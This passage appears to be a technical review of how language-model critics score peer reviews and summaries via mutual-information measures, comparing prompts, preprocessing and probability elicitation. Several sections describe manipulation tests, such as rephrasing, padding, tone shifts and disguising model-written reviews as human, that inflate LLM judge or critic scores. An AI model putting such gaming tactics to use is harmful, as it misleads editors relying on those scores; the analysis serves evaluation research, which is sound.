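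The token version did better on ICLR, but the judgment version was more sensitive to deleted judgments on Yelp. The judgment version also depended heavily on which model it used. With Llama-2 in place of GPT-4, deleting half the sentences of ICLR reviews no longer lowered the score (p = 0.76).

The effects on Yelp are small despite the low p-values. With a drop of 0.07 standard deviations, the damaged review still scores higher almost half the time. Lu and colleagues suspect that Yelp reviews are harder to predict because they are shorter and more varied. They point out that incentives depend only on the expected score, but a reviewer paid for only a few reviews would still notice the noise in the scores.

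For a harder test, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write reviews from the full ICLR papers. They then replaced the first human review with one of these and kept the second human review as the peer report. They used only the token version here, on both raw and preprocessed text.

| Text | Abstract in the prompt | Drop with a GPT-3.5 review | Drop with a GPT-4 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 8.1 (0.25), p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.5 (−0.02), p = 0.64 |
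| Preprocessed | No | 10.0 (0.52), p = 5.0 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.9 (0.14), p = 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Raw | Yes | 13.8 (0.58), p = 9.5 × 10⁻³⁴ | 12.9 (0.55), p = 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Preprocessed | Yes | 9.2 (0.65), p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 5.4 (0.36), p = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

On raw text without the abstract, GPT-4's reviews scored as well as the human ones. Yet a designer who relied only on the simpler tests would have picked this worse version over preprocessing, because its scores dropped more for bad reviews. On ICLR, the standardized drop was 1.75 for a review of another paper and 0.65 for deleted sentences, against 1.01 and 0.34 after preprocessing. Lu and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the summaries in reviews. A review of another paper has the wrong summary, and deleting sentences removes part of the right one, so a critic that relies on summaries passes both tests easily. But such a critic has little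 basis for scoring GPT-4's reviews below human ones, because GPT-4 can also write a good summary.

With raw text, adding the abstract to the prompt produced a large gap between the scores of human and GPT-4 reviews, even larger than with preprocessing. But GPT-4 reviews scored barely higher than GPT-3.5 reviews. Lu and colleagues suspect that the two models write in a similar style, unlike that of human reviewers, and that this style affected the scores. If so, a reviewer could avoid much of the penalty for using a model by having the text rewritten to sound human. With both preprocessing and the abstract, human reviews scored highest, followed by GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5, with clear gaps between them.

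The score differences between paired reviews were roughly bell-shaped. If they are normally distributed, a human review outscores a GPT-4 review of the same paper about 56 percent of the time with preprocessing alone, and 64 percent when the prompt also contains the abstract. At those rates, an editor who pays by score would need many reviews from the same person to tell a diligent reviewer from one who submits GPT-4's work. Nobody rated the individual reviews for quality, so the expected ranking of human over GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 is an assumption.

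Yelp played no part in the test of GSPPM because the data contained no suitable synopsis of the restaurants.

### Do the results hold up in newer tests?

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, compared the same three treatments of text with newer models. Llama-3.1 8B computed the probabilities and GPT-4o preprocessed the text. Their score, GEM, also subtracts the baseline log P(y), so it estimates PMI. In one test, an instructor had graded about 180 student reviews of project proposals. GEM's rank correlation with these grades was 0.30 for raw text, 0.43 after preprocessing, and 0.48 with both preprocessing and a synopsis. The proposals had no abstracts, so GPT-4o wrote abstracts for them, which suggests that the method can be used even when no synopsis exists.

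In another test, on ICLR 2023 papers, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote reviews from the abstract alone. Replacing human reviews with these lowered the score by 0.19 standard deviations after preprocessing and by 0.57 with the abstract in the prompt. The larger drop fits the purpose of adding the abstract, which is to avoid rewarding reviews for information already in it. These figures are in standard deviations of the scores, so they aren't comparable with the numbers in brackets above. For raw text the paper reports a rise of 0.02, but it prints the same three raw-text figures for two sets of tests, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

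The results depended on which model did the preprocessing. When Llama-3.2 with 90 billion parameters replaced GPT-4o, the correlation of the preprocessed version with the instructor's grades fell to 0.27. With Llama-3.2, adding meaningless sentences to ICLR reviews raised their scores by 0.14 standard deviations, and having Llama-3.1 rephrase the reviews raised scores by 0.12. Neither change had raised scores with GPT-4o. A preprocessing prompt that works well with one model may fail to remove padding with another.

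The choice of synopsis can even determine whether human or model reviews score higher. In Xu and colleagues' 2024 tests, several large models wrote reviews that outscored the average human review, both without a synopsis and with the abstract in the prompt. Human reviewers scored highest only when the synopsis also listed the strengths and weaknesses stated in the reviewed paper. Their explanation is that strong models easily pick up such statements, while human reviewers often don't repeat them. Including only the abstract therefore does little to prevent a reviewer from scoring well by having a model read the whole paper. The designer has to decide which parts of the paper count as low-effort information, and that boundary changes as models improve.

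The most recent evidence is less favorable to preprocessing alone. In the 2026 comparison by Xu and colleagues, the token-based score with preprocessing failed 7 of 30 manipulation tests, five of them on ICLR 2026 reviews. On that dataset, scores rose by 0.07 standard deviations when a model rephrased the reviews, and by 0.13 to 0.14 when it made them more positive, more hedged or more extreme. Reviews written from the abstract alone did not score significantly lower than the originals. The comparison left out the synopsis version, which Lu and colleagues designed for such reviews. But a synopsis has no obvious effect on tone, and the preprocessing prompt deliberately keeps some of the tone by requiring every line to state whether the reviewer appreciates or criticizes something.

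## Should the critic be asked which text is better or whether two texts share a source?

If a model doesn't return token probabilities, the designer has to choose a question to ask it about two texts. Robertson and Koyejo asked GPT-4o-mini which text is better, the usual question for an LLM judge, and also whether the two texts come from the same source. They compared how well the answers to each question separated careful texts from careless or misleading ones. They published the study in August 2025 and a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

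When a critic judges which text is better, one author can win only if the other loses. Robertson (2026), in *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs*, calls this zero-sum and contrasts it with asking whether two texts share a source, where a yes benefits both authors. Under the second question, an author gains nothing from outdoing the other and, if the critic is accurate, nothing from leaving information out.

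### The two prompts part by part

| Part | Judge prompt | Critic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role | An impartial judge of the quality of two reviews | An evaluator of whether two responses could come from agents working on the same task |
| Background | A reminder that the judge doesn't know the paper | A short task description: "Scientific paper peer review task" |
| Question | Which review is better overall? | Do the responses show evidence of the same task or source? |
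| What to consider | Clarity, coherence, depth and informativeness | Shared specific details, facts or entities; similar topics or themes; overlap that would be unlikely with different sources |
| Possible answers | A, B or a tie | Significant Gain, Little Gain or No Gain |

A second version of the judge also sees the source, such as the paper under review. The critic never does.

The critic prompt depends heavily on its list of cues, which direct the model to the particular paper. The prompt's opening, read literally, describes any two reviews, because both come from agents working on a "peer review task". A model that read it this way would answer yes for every pair, and the score would be zero.

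The cue about unlikely overlap comes closest to the best possible yes-or-no rule, because such overlap would be rare in mismatched pairs. It also gives the model a reason to ignore remarks that fit any paper, such as a request for more experiments. The cue about topics is less useful for reviews, because the abstract already reveals the topic. An editor who wants to reward judgment could replace it with a cue about shared criticisms and the reasons for them, but the experiments used only the wording above.

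Small changes to the question can alter its meaning. In the talk slides *Measuring Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson (2026) suggests asking "Are output A and B consistent with the same prompt?" This works if the prompt contains the paper being reviewed. But if the prompt contains only general instructions given to all reviewers, two reviews of different papers would also be consistent with the same prompt.

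### From three labels to one score

Computing the critic's score requires a yes or no for each pair, but the prompt offers three labels. Robertson and Koyejo reduce the labels to a decision between a real pair and a shuffled one without stating which of the two "Little Gain" counts as. Robertson's earlier code, cataloged by Ecosyste.ms, stores each critic result as 0 or 1, which also leaves the treatment of "Little Gain" unclear.

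The choice can make a large difference because the prompt defines "Little Gain" as some shared elements but also differences. That describes many pairs of independent reviews of one paper, and also many pairs of reviews of two papers in the same field. Suppose a critic gives its labels at these rates:

| Label | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significant Gain | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Little Gain | 0.30 | 0.45 |
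| No Gain | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If only "Significant Gain" counts as a yes, the score is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. If "Little Gain" counts too, it is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. A more cautious model might use "Significant Gain" for 20 percent of matched pairs and 1 percent of mismatched ones, and "Little Gain" for 60 and 19 percent. The strict rule would then give 0.19 and the lenient one 0.60, so the better rule depends on the model.

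Either rule gives a valid lower bound on TVD-MI if the designer fixes it in advance. A designer who picks the rule after seeing the results may pick the one that did better by chance. It is safer to choose the rule on a separate sample of matched and mismatched pairs, or to ask the critic for a yes or no in the first place.

When an item has more than two texts, Robertson and Koyejo compare each text with all the others and add up its pairwise scores.

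### Ten domains and thirty ways to write

The experiments covered two sets of German-to-English translations, seven sets of summaries and one set of reviews of ICLR 2023 papers. Compression, the length of the source divided by the length of the output, ranges from 1.1 for one set of translations to 20.2 for the reviews.

For each item, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 texts, each following a different instruction. Human texts, such as the actual ICLR reviews, were an additional type. Robertson and Koyejo sorted the instructions into two groups.

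- **Good faith:** 4 to 6 instructions per domain ask for an accurate text, and 10 to 16 ask for an unusual style that preserves the content, such as a poetic translation or a harsh review.
- **Problematic:** 4 to 10 instructions ask for distortions, such as a review that describes a different method from the one in the paper, and 4 or 5 ask for minimal effort, such as notes that would fit any machine learning paper.

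The model first took notes on the paper according to its instruction, then turned those notes into a review using a fixed template. All model-written reviews therefore have the same sections, beginning with a summary of the paper.

Robertson and Koyejo preregistered their hypotheses. They predicted that every measure based on mutual information would separate the two groups with an effect size above 0.5. They also expected performance to decline steadily with compression, and bounded measures such as TVD-MI to be the most stable.

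The prediction about compression failed. Robertson and Koyejo describe an inverted U that peaks at a compression of about 10. They suggest that translations are too similar to reveal how their authors worked, while honest reviews differ so much that distortions no longer stand out. The evidence for this curve is weak because the two lowest compressions are both translations and the highest is the only set of reviews, so the type of task could explain the pattern equally well. The first version of the paper listed compression as its second research question, but a later version replaced it with a test on individual pairs of texts.

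### How well did each question separate the groups?

The table reports Cohen's d and AUC. Cohen's d is the difference between the average scores of the good-faith and problematic groups, in standard deviations, and a negative value means the problematic texts scored higher. AUC is the chance that a random pair of faithful texts scores higher than a random pair with one faithful and one problematic text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

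| Domain | Compression | d, TVD-MI | d, judge with source | d, judge without source | AUC, TVD-MI | AUC, judge with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14 (translation) | 1.1 | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.24 | 0.710 | 0.559 |
| Opus Books (translation) | 1.3 | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 | 0.703 | 0.681 |
| SamSum (dialogues) | 4.8 | 6.14 | 2.70 | 0.54 | 0.754 | 0.572 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 6.7 | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 | 0.753 | 0.624 |
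| Multi-News (sets of news articles) | 9.0 | 6.55 | 4.06 | 0.54 | 0.755 | 0.545 |
| BillSum (legislation) | 9.3 | 5.91 | 4.23 | 0.16 | 0.732 | 0.579 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 13.8 | 5.87 | 3.55 | 0.72 | 0.762 | 0.626 |
| Reddit TIFU (personal stories) | 16.1 | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 | 0.772 | 0.541 |
| XSum (news) | 18.5 | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 | 0.767 | 0.583 |
| ICLR 2023 (reviews) | 20.2 | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 | 0.544 | 0.492 |

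Robertson and Koyejo report a mean effect size of 5.20 for TVD-MI, although the ten values in their table average 5.31. The judge averages 3.51 with the source and 0.29 without it. TVD-MI, GPPM, and a measure that estimates Shannon mutual information from token probabilities all pass the preregistered threshold of 0.5 in all ten domains. With the source, the judge passes in nine.

Robertson and Koyejo count six passes for the judge without the source, but only four of its values exceed 0.5. To reach six, the count must include −0.62 on Opus Books and −1.69 on ICLR. The judge preferred the problematic texts in both cases, so paying reviewers based on these verdicts would have rewarded the wrong ones.

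An effect size above 5 comes from comparing, for each item, a group of good-faith texts with a group of problematic ones, so much of the noise in individual scores cancels out. Detection is far less reliable for single pairs, where an AUC of 0.76 is typical of the summaries. If single scores were normally distributed, that AUC would correspond to a d of only about 1, whereas with a d of 5 a good-faith text would almost never score below a problematic one. Editors rarely have more than a few reviews of a paper, so their results would be closer to those for single pairs.

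The critic had the least success on peer review, the standard example of a task without a correct answer. Its AUC on ICLR reviews was 0.544, barely better than guessing. GPPM and the estimate of Shannon information did worse, at 0.417 and 0.484.

The AUC values may also understate the judge's ability. Robertson and Koyejo average each pair's score over both directions. A consistent judge that prefers text A to text B records a win in one direction and a loss in the other, so the average is the same for every pair, however bad B is. Even a perfect judge would therefore get an AUC near 0.5 unless it called some pairs a tie. The question about a shared source avoids this problem because its answer describes the pair as a whole. The effect sizes are a fairer comparison than the AUC values.

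### Invented content

Judges can reward texts for content that isn't in the source. For example, the "Conspiracy Theory" instruction is to summarize an article's main points while adding subtle hints of hidden agendas. The judge rated these summaries above human ones, even when it had access to the article.

The critic narrowly avoided this mistake, scoring the conspiracy summaries at 0.623 and the human ones at 0.636. The near tie makes sense because a summary that adds a conspiracy to correct facts still shares those facts with the other summaries. The critic detects missing information much more easily than added falsehoods, and it scored minimal-effort summaries at only 0.386.

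The results for ICLR reviews are more mixed.

| Type of review | TVD-MI | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, by GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.698 | 0.909 |
| Human | 0.818 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
| Low effort | 0.894 | 0.539 | 0.777 |
| Subtly altered results | 0.893 | 0.565 | 0.750 |
| Different method described | 0.758 | 0.615 | 0.913 |

Both judges scored human reviews below all three kinds of problematic review. The judge without the paper gave its highest score to reviews that described the wrong method, which it could not check. The critic ranked those reviews last because their descriptions of what the paper does contradicted the other reviews. But it gave near-maximum scores to reviews written with minimal effort and to reviews with altered results, placing both above the human reviews.

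One likely reason is that nearly all the other reviews of each paper came from GPT-4o-mini and followed the same template, so a human review had less in common with them. Human reviews might score higher if they were compared with other human reviews. The low-effort reviews probably did well because even a short summary of a paper is enough to identify it.

### Changing only the surface

Robertson and Koyejo also altered the Reddit summaries in four ways that leave their meaning intact. They flipped the case of letters, imposed a standard format, added constant padding and inserted artificial context markers.

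| Alteration | Change in TVD-MI score | AUC, TVD-MI | AUC, GPPM | AUC, judge with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.772 | 0.638 | 0.541 |
| Flipped case | +0.070 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.520 |
| Standard format | +0.077 | 0.746 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| Padding | +0.029 | 0.760 | 0.603 | 0.535 |
| Context markers | +0.113 | 0.716 | 0.608 | 0.505 |

The critic's AUC stayed above 0.70 throughout, but all four alterations raised its scores without adding anything about the stories. The data processing inequality does not prevent this when all authors add the same material.

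The alterations reduced TVD-MI's effect size by an average of 1.48, from an initial 7.23, and GPPM's by an average of 0.19, from 3.76. TVD-MI still separated the groups best afterward. The first version of the paper reports the losses as percentages, with 31 percent for TVD-MI and 2,157 percent for the judge without the source. These figures seem to divide each method's largest loss by its initial effect size. The judge's percentage is so large because its effect size started at about 0.05 and dropped by 1.0.

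In separate experiments, Xu and colleagues confirmed that judges are easy to manipulate. Manipulations significantly raised the scores that four newer judge models gave in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, even though these judges matched human ratings better than any other method compared that doesn't use mutual information.

### Why measure total variation?

The choice of TVD-MI over Shannon information also rests on a theorem about small samples. Robertson and Koyejo consider an editor who has N pairs of texts and knows nothing about the texts except which ones occur more than once. The editor wants a certified lower bound, meaning a number that is below the true mutual information with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. The theorem limits how high such a number can be. Both measures belong to a family called f-mutual information, in which a function f determines how strongly the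 measure responds to pairs that are more or less common than chance. For any whole number k, the bound is at most

f(M) / M + (1 − 1/M) f(0), where M = 2kN²

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k. For Shannon information, f(t) = t log t and the ceiling is log M. For TVD-MI, f(t) = ½ |t − 1| and the ceiling is 1 − 1/M.

With N = 100 and k = 10, M is 200,000. The ceiling for Shannon information is then ln(200,000), or about 12.2 nats. Even if the texts shared 50 nats, the editor could rarely certify more than 12.2. The ceiling for TVD-MI is 0.999995, which is no real restriction because TVD-MI can't exceed 1.

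The reason resembles the birthday problem. Imagine 200,000 equally likely texts, each of which always occurs with the same partner, so that each pair shares ln(200,000) nats. A sample of 100 contains 4,950 possible coincidences, so the chance of seeing any text twice is only about 2.5 percent. Otherwise, every text in the sample is different, as it would be if there were billions of possible texts and far more shared information. A valid bound has to hold for both collections, so it can't exceed the smaller collection's ln(200,000) nats.

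Larger samples raise the ceiling slowly. With the same k, certifying 20 nats would take at least 4,925 pairs, and each additional 10 nats would take about 148 times as many, so 30 nats would take about 731,000. TVD-MI is easier to estimate because a fixed yes-or-no critic requires only two proportions. If the critic answers yes for 80 percent of matched pairs and 50 percent of mismatched ones, with 100 pairs of each kind, the score is 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.064.

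This is an argument for using TVD-MI, but it doesn't favor any particular wording. If GPT-4o-mini answers the wrong question, its score is still a lower bound on TVD-MI, but the bound may be too close to zero to be useful. The theorem doesn't rule out scores based on token probabilities either. It applies to methods that use only how often texts repeat, whereas a language model has already learned a lot about which texts belong together. Robertson and Koyejo make the same point when they explain why their critics do much better than the worst case.

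Another of their results applies when two authors can each observe more than two things. If a payment depends only on how probable their reports are together and separately, and neither author can gain by processing a report, the payment must be a form of f-mutual information. This result also leaves open how to phrase the prompt that estimates the payment.

### Did the question make the difference?

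Robertson and Koyejo conclude that the question matters more than the sophistication of the method, because the same model did so much better as a critic than as a judge. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question, because the prompts also differ in their cues, background information and answer labels. The critic gets a list of evidence to look for, while the judge gets four general qualities, none of which is accuracy. Asking the judge which text is more faithful to the source might have narrowed the gap.

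A cleaner experiment would change one part of the prompt at a time. Both prompts could use the same three labels and the same cues about specific details, and differ only in whether the question is about quality or a shared source. The judge could also rate each text separately, so that it no longer has to choose the better one.

The grouping of the texts favors the critic as well. Translating a text "as if it were a line of poetry" counts as good faith, while using only words a child could understand counts as low effort. A judge who prefers the simple translation to the poetic one loses points, although many readers would share that preference. In the reviews, an obsession with notation counts as a style, but an obsession with benchmark numbers counts as a distortion. These labels make sense for studying preserved information but are a poor standard for judging quality.

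The judge's access to the source may matter as much as the question. Giving the judge the source raised its average effect size from 0.29 to 3.51, and it then did better than TVD-MI on Opus Books and PubMed. Robertson and Koyejo repeated the comparison with Llama-3.3-70B on those two domains, and the judge with the source won both again. They did not retest the other eight domains, so nobody has used a second model to confirm TVD-MI's advantage over a judge with the source.

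There is only weak evidence that the critic's scores agree with human judgments. In a test on scientific reviews and medical texts, TVD-MI had a correlation of 0.110 with human agreement on correctness, compared with 0.020 to 0.035 for LLM judges, according to the description of Robertson's earlier code on Ecosyste.ms. Even TVD-MI's correlation explains only about 1 percent of the variation. Robertson also stresses in the post on 50 models that TVD-MI measures shared information, not correctness.

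The choice depends on whether the critic can see the source. If it can't, asking which text is better is risky, because the critic may prefer fluent text with invented content. If it can, this question is a serious alternative for translations and summaries, although authors may still manipulate the critic. In both cases, asking whether two texts share a source has a clearer link to peer prediction, because the answers estimate a quantity that honest authors have no reason to reduce.

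### Reducing the number of comparisons

Comparing every text with every other one is expensive. With 30 authors there are 435 pairs per item, or 87,000 pairs for 200 items. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, the October 2025 follow-up by Robertson, reduces this cost with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. The follow-up applies it to TVD-MI scores:

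score of author i on item j ≈ ability of author i − difficulty of item j

Suppose author A scores 0.5 on one item and 0.3 on another, so the second item is harder by 0.2. If author B scores 0.4 on the first item, the model predicts 0.2 on the second without a critic having to compare B's text there. Real scores follow this pattern only roughly. When Robertson checked random sets of two authors and two items, the median error was 0.08 to 0.15, depending on the domain.

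The approximation was good enough to rank authors. On the PubMed summaries, a third of the author-item scores produced nearly the same ranking as the full data, with a rank correlation of 0.972. The typical error in predicting unseen scores rose only from 0.111 to 0.117. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3-70B as the critic also produced a similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.872.

Robertson describes this as three times fewer evaluations, but the number of critic calls may fall by less because each score is an average over comparisons with all other authors. Scoring 10 of 30 authors on an item still takes 245 of the 435 comparisons. To cut two-thirds of the calls, a designer would also have to compare each text with fewer peers, which makes the scores noisier.

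The method can't make up for a weak critic either. Even after averaging over many items, the AUC for telling faithful authors from problematic ones was only 0.646 on ICLR reviews, compared with 0.967 on PubMed summaries. The follow-up also describes the critic's task as deciding whether two responses come from the same agent, although it reuses the data from the original study. A designer should not copy that description into a prompt, because a model could decide by recognizing an author's style, even when the two texts are about different items.

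In the post on 50 models, a model writes specific questions instead of comparing whole texts. Robertson had 50 copies of Claude analyze how long a journal takes to reach decisions, and 36 finished. Another copy read their reports, wrote 15 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each report. One question was whether the report gave a median of about 45 days. This method takes 540 answers. Comparing all pairs of reports would take 630, and the difference grows quickly with the number of reports.

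The answers showed that 31 reports measured the delay from the third review and 5 measured it from the first. These answers are also easier to check than a general verdict about a shared source. But the TVD-MI in this experiment measures how strongly the answers to different questions are related across all the reports, so it doesn't give each author a score. It was 0.140, only slightly above the average of 0.130 that Robertson got after randomly shuffling the answers, though the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0035).

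## How should a critic be asked for a probability?

Estimating PMI takes more than a yes or no, so a model that doesn't reveal its token probabilities has to state a probability in its answer. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* that most leading reasoning models give no access to token probabilities, and that the probabilities a model assigns straight after the prompt may differ from those it would assign after reasoning.

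Woodrow and Piech compared five prompts that ask for probabilities. They chose tasks in which several people had answered the same question, so they could check the models' probabilities against actual frequencies.

### Five prompts

| Name | What the model has to state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-PMI | The PMI itself | The stated number |
| Direct-Split | P(y given x) and, in a separate prompt, P(y) | Difference of the two logarithms |
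| InfoNCE | Probabilities for a closed list of candidates, which must sum to 1 | Logarithm of the probability for y |
| MarginalNCE | The same closed list and, in a separate prompt, P(y) | Difference of the two logarithms |
| PromptNCE | Probabilities for the same candidates and for "OTHER" and, in a separate prompt, P(y) | Difference of the two logarithms |

"NCE" stands for noise-contrastive estimation, a technique in which a model learns by distinguishing real data from decoys. Here the model doesn't learn, but the list of candidates plays the same role.

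The Direct-PMI prompt gives the model the formula, so for the associated words "shove" and "push" the model must compute ln(0.94 / 0.0005), or 7.54 nats, in one step. With Direct-Split, the model gives the two probabilities and the designer does the arithmetic. The other three prompts show "push" among several possible responses.

### Why a closed list inflates the answer

A closed list forces the model to divide all the probability among the candidates on it. Let p be the true probability of the target, and let S be the true total for all listed candidates, including the target. A model that knows the true probabilities and follows the instruction will state

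p / S

and the logarithm of this is too high by log(1/S). Suppose the target has a probability of 0.10 and the other listed labels total 0.10. Then S is 0.20 and the model has to answer 0.50, an error of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Subtracting a base rate, as MarginalNCE does, leaves this error in place.

The ranking of items would stay the same if S were equal for every item, but it can change when S varies. Suppose another item has a target with probability 0.30 and a list that covers 0.90 in total. The model then answers 0.33, so the more probable target ranks below the less probable one.

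In peer prediction, a closed list also limits how much an informative report can raise the score. For example, a list might contain the peer review and four other texts, each with a true probability of 0.001 after an empty report. An informative report raises the peer review's probability to 0.10 and leaves the other four unchanged. The true log score rises by ln 100, or 4.61 nats. On the closed list, the stated probability rises from 0.20 to 0.96, a gain of only 1.57 nats. With five candidates, the gain over a report that leaves them all equally likely cannot exceed ln 5.

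PromptNCE tells the model that the list is partial and that OTHER should take the remaining probability. In the first example, OTHER would get 0.80 and the target would keep its 0.10. If the list already covers every possible response, OTHER gets zero probability and the prompt works like one with a closed list.

A designer could also ask about each candidate separately, but the probabilities may then add up to more than 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that knows nothing about a person and assigns 0.60 to a birth year of 1980 and 0.60 to 1990. Their method divides each probability by the total, but only if the total exceeds 1. The two birth years would drop to 0.50 each, while two labels with 0.10 each would stay the same. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found the same problem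 in Jev, a model built to return probabilities. When they asked it about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average.

The OTHER option has its own problem with long texts, because the chance that a second reviewer writes exactly the listed review is practically zero. A model that takes the question literally should therefore assign all the probability to OTHER. Woodrow and Piech recognize a milder form of this problem, in which OTHER includes the probability of near-synonyms of the target. A prompt for reviews would have to define a match more loosely, for example as a review that makes the same main points.

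### Agreement with human frequencies

Woodrow and Piech used three datasets. Words contains free associations to cue words, with 10,469 different responses. In GoEmotions, three to five raters labeled each Reddit comment with any of 28 emotions. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 each estimated probabilities for 500 pairs per dataset, none of which had been used to develop the prompts.

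The next table shows the rank correlation between Claude Sonnet 4's estimates of P(y given x) and the human frequencies. Each list had five candidates, except for ChaosNLI, where it had all three labels. For comparison, the table includes GEM, the score by Xu and colleagues that uses token probabilities, here from two sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Method | Words | GoEmotions | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
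| PromptNCE | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Closed list | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| No list (Direct-Split) | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| GEM, 70 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| GEM, 8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The advantage of OTHER over the closed list is larger when the list leaves out a larger share of the responses, as the argument about S predicts. Five candidates make up 0.05 percent of the responses in Words and 18 percent of the emotions in GoEmotions, while the list for ChaosNLI includes all three labels. The advantage is 0.24 on Words, 0.05 on GoEmotions and 0 on ChaosNLI. On Words, the closed list did worse than no list.

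The correlations for GoEmotions are low throughout, partly because three to five raters give only a rough estimate of the true frequency. The closed-list prompt also misdescribes the study by stating that a rater chooses exactly one emotion, although raters could choose several.

PromptNCE beats the larger GEM model on Words and GoEmotions by less than the standard error of 0.04. A designer who has access to the token probabilities of a large open model therefore gains little on those two tasks from asking the critic to state a probability. The gain on ChaosNLI is much larger.

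Lengthening the closed list reduces its disadvantage. With 25 candidates, its correlation on Words rose to 0.38, compared with 0.50 for PromptNCE. In the same runs, PromptNCE also led on ChaosNLI, 0.83 to 0.76. The ChaosNLI list still had only three labels, so the effect of OTHER can't explain both this lead and the earlier tie, and differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

### Base rates are harder

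Estimating PMI also requires P(y). The rank correlations with the true PMI, again for Claude Sonnet 4, look quite different from those for the conditional probability.

| Method | Words | GoEmotions | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-PMI | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| InfoNCE (closed list, no base rate) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Direct-Split | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| MarginalNCE (closed list with base rate) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
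| PromptNCE | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Direct-Split with true base rates | 0.89 | 0.66 | No real change |
| PromptNCE with true base rates | 0.88 | 0.65 | No real change |
| True base rates alone | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

On Words and GoEmotions, asking for the two probabilities separately works much better than asking for PMI outright. But the three methods that subtract a base rate perform so similarly there that PromptNCE loses its lead. All three use the same base-rate estimates and share the same errors. The pattern is similar with GPT-5.2, with weaker results on GoEmotions and slightly better ones on Words for the two list methods.

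Woodrow and Piech explain the differences between datasets with a ratio of variances:

R = Var[log P(y)] / Var[log P(y | x)]

PMI is the difference between these two logarithms. If base rates vary much more than conditional probabilities, they largely determine which pairs have a high PMI. R is 3.9 for Words, 2.7 for GoEmotions and 0.07 for ChaosNLI. For "shove" and "push", the PMI falls by only 0.16 nats if a model outputs a conditional probability of 0.80 instead of 0.94, but by 2.30 nats if it outputs a base rate of 0.005 instead of 0.0005. Computing R requires the true frequencies, so a designer can't use it to decide in advance how much effort to put into the base rate. Whole reviews probably have a high R, because a long review is far less probable than a short one whatever the other reviewer wrote.

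The last row of the table shows why a high correlation with PMI is weak evidence that a critic has understood the texts. On GoEmotions, ranking the pairs by how rare the emotion is, without reading any comments, would reach a correlation of 0.77. Combining the same true base rates with the model's conditional estimates gives only 0.65.

Wording does help with base rates. A plain prompt asks how often "push" is the first response across random cues. A more detailed prompt adds sample cues with common responses, a list of other target words, and typical values, such as 0.001 to 0.01 for very common responses and 0.00001 to 0.0001 for most. On Words, the correlation between stated and true base rates was 0.63 for both models with the plain prompt. With the detailed prompt, it rose to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.81 for GPT-5.2. On GoEmotions, it rose from below 0.45 to above 0.7 for both.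 But the typical values reveal part of the answer, and an editor working with a new kind of text wouldn't have them.

Models can misjudge base rates even after reading the items. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label 2,000 comments from GoEmotions 40 times each. Compared with human raters, three of the models used "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often and "neutral" 12 to 14 points less often. Counting a model's own labels is therefore not a safe substitute for asking it about the base rate.

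This problem is smaller than the table suggests when the scores are used to pay authors. P(y) doesn't affect an author's incentives, so the editor may leave it out, as GPPM does, and then the relevant correlations are those for P(y given x). Base rates matter when the editor compares scores across items or measures how much information the reports share overall.

### Repetition and examples

Averaging several runs barely improved the estimates. GPT-5.2 answered the Direct-Split question about P(y given x) ten times for each of 50 word pairs. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.86 with one another but only about 0.43 with the true ranking, and averaging all ten runs raised the latter only to 0.44. The model makes similar mistakes each time, so a designer who checks only whether a critic's answers are consistent would overestimate its accuracy.

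Adding examples to the prompt didn't consistently help. Eight examples raised GPT-5.2's correlation on Words from 0.39 to 0.45 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.44 to 0.37. With 80 pairs per dataset and standard errors of about 0.1 on Words, this test could have missed a moderate benefit. A prompt that drew attention to the whole distribution of responses lowered the correlation for both models on both datasets tested.

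Correcting the numbers afterward was more effective. Woodrow and Piech fitted a curve that maps stated probabilities to actual frequencies without changing their order. The correction can still reorder PMI values, because PMI combines two probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 against a base rate of 0.1 for one pair, and 0.2 against 0.04 for another. The ratios are 4 and 5, so the second pair ranks higher. If the second base rate should be 0.08, its ratio falls to 2.5 and the first pair ranks higher, even though the first base rate is still the larger one. On GoEmotions, such corrections raised PromptNCE's correlation with PMI from 0.47 to 0.67 in the runs with 25 candidates. They require 200 pairs with known frequencies, which nobody has for reviews.
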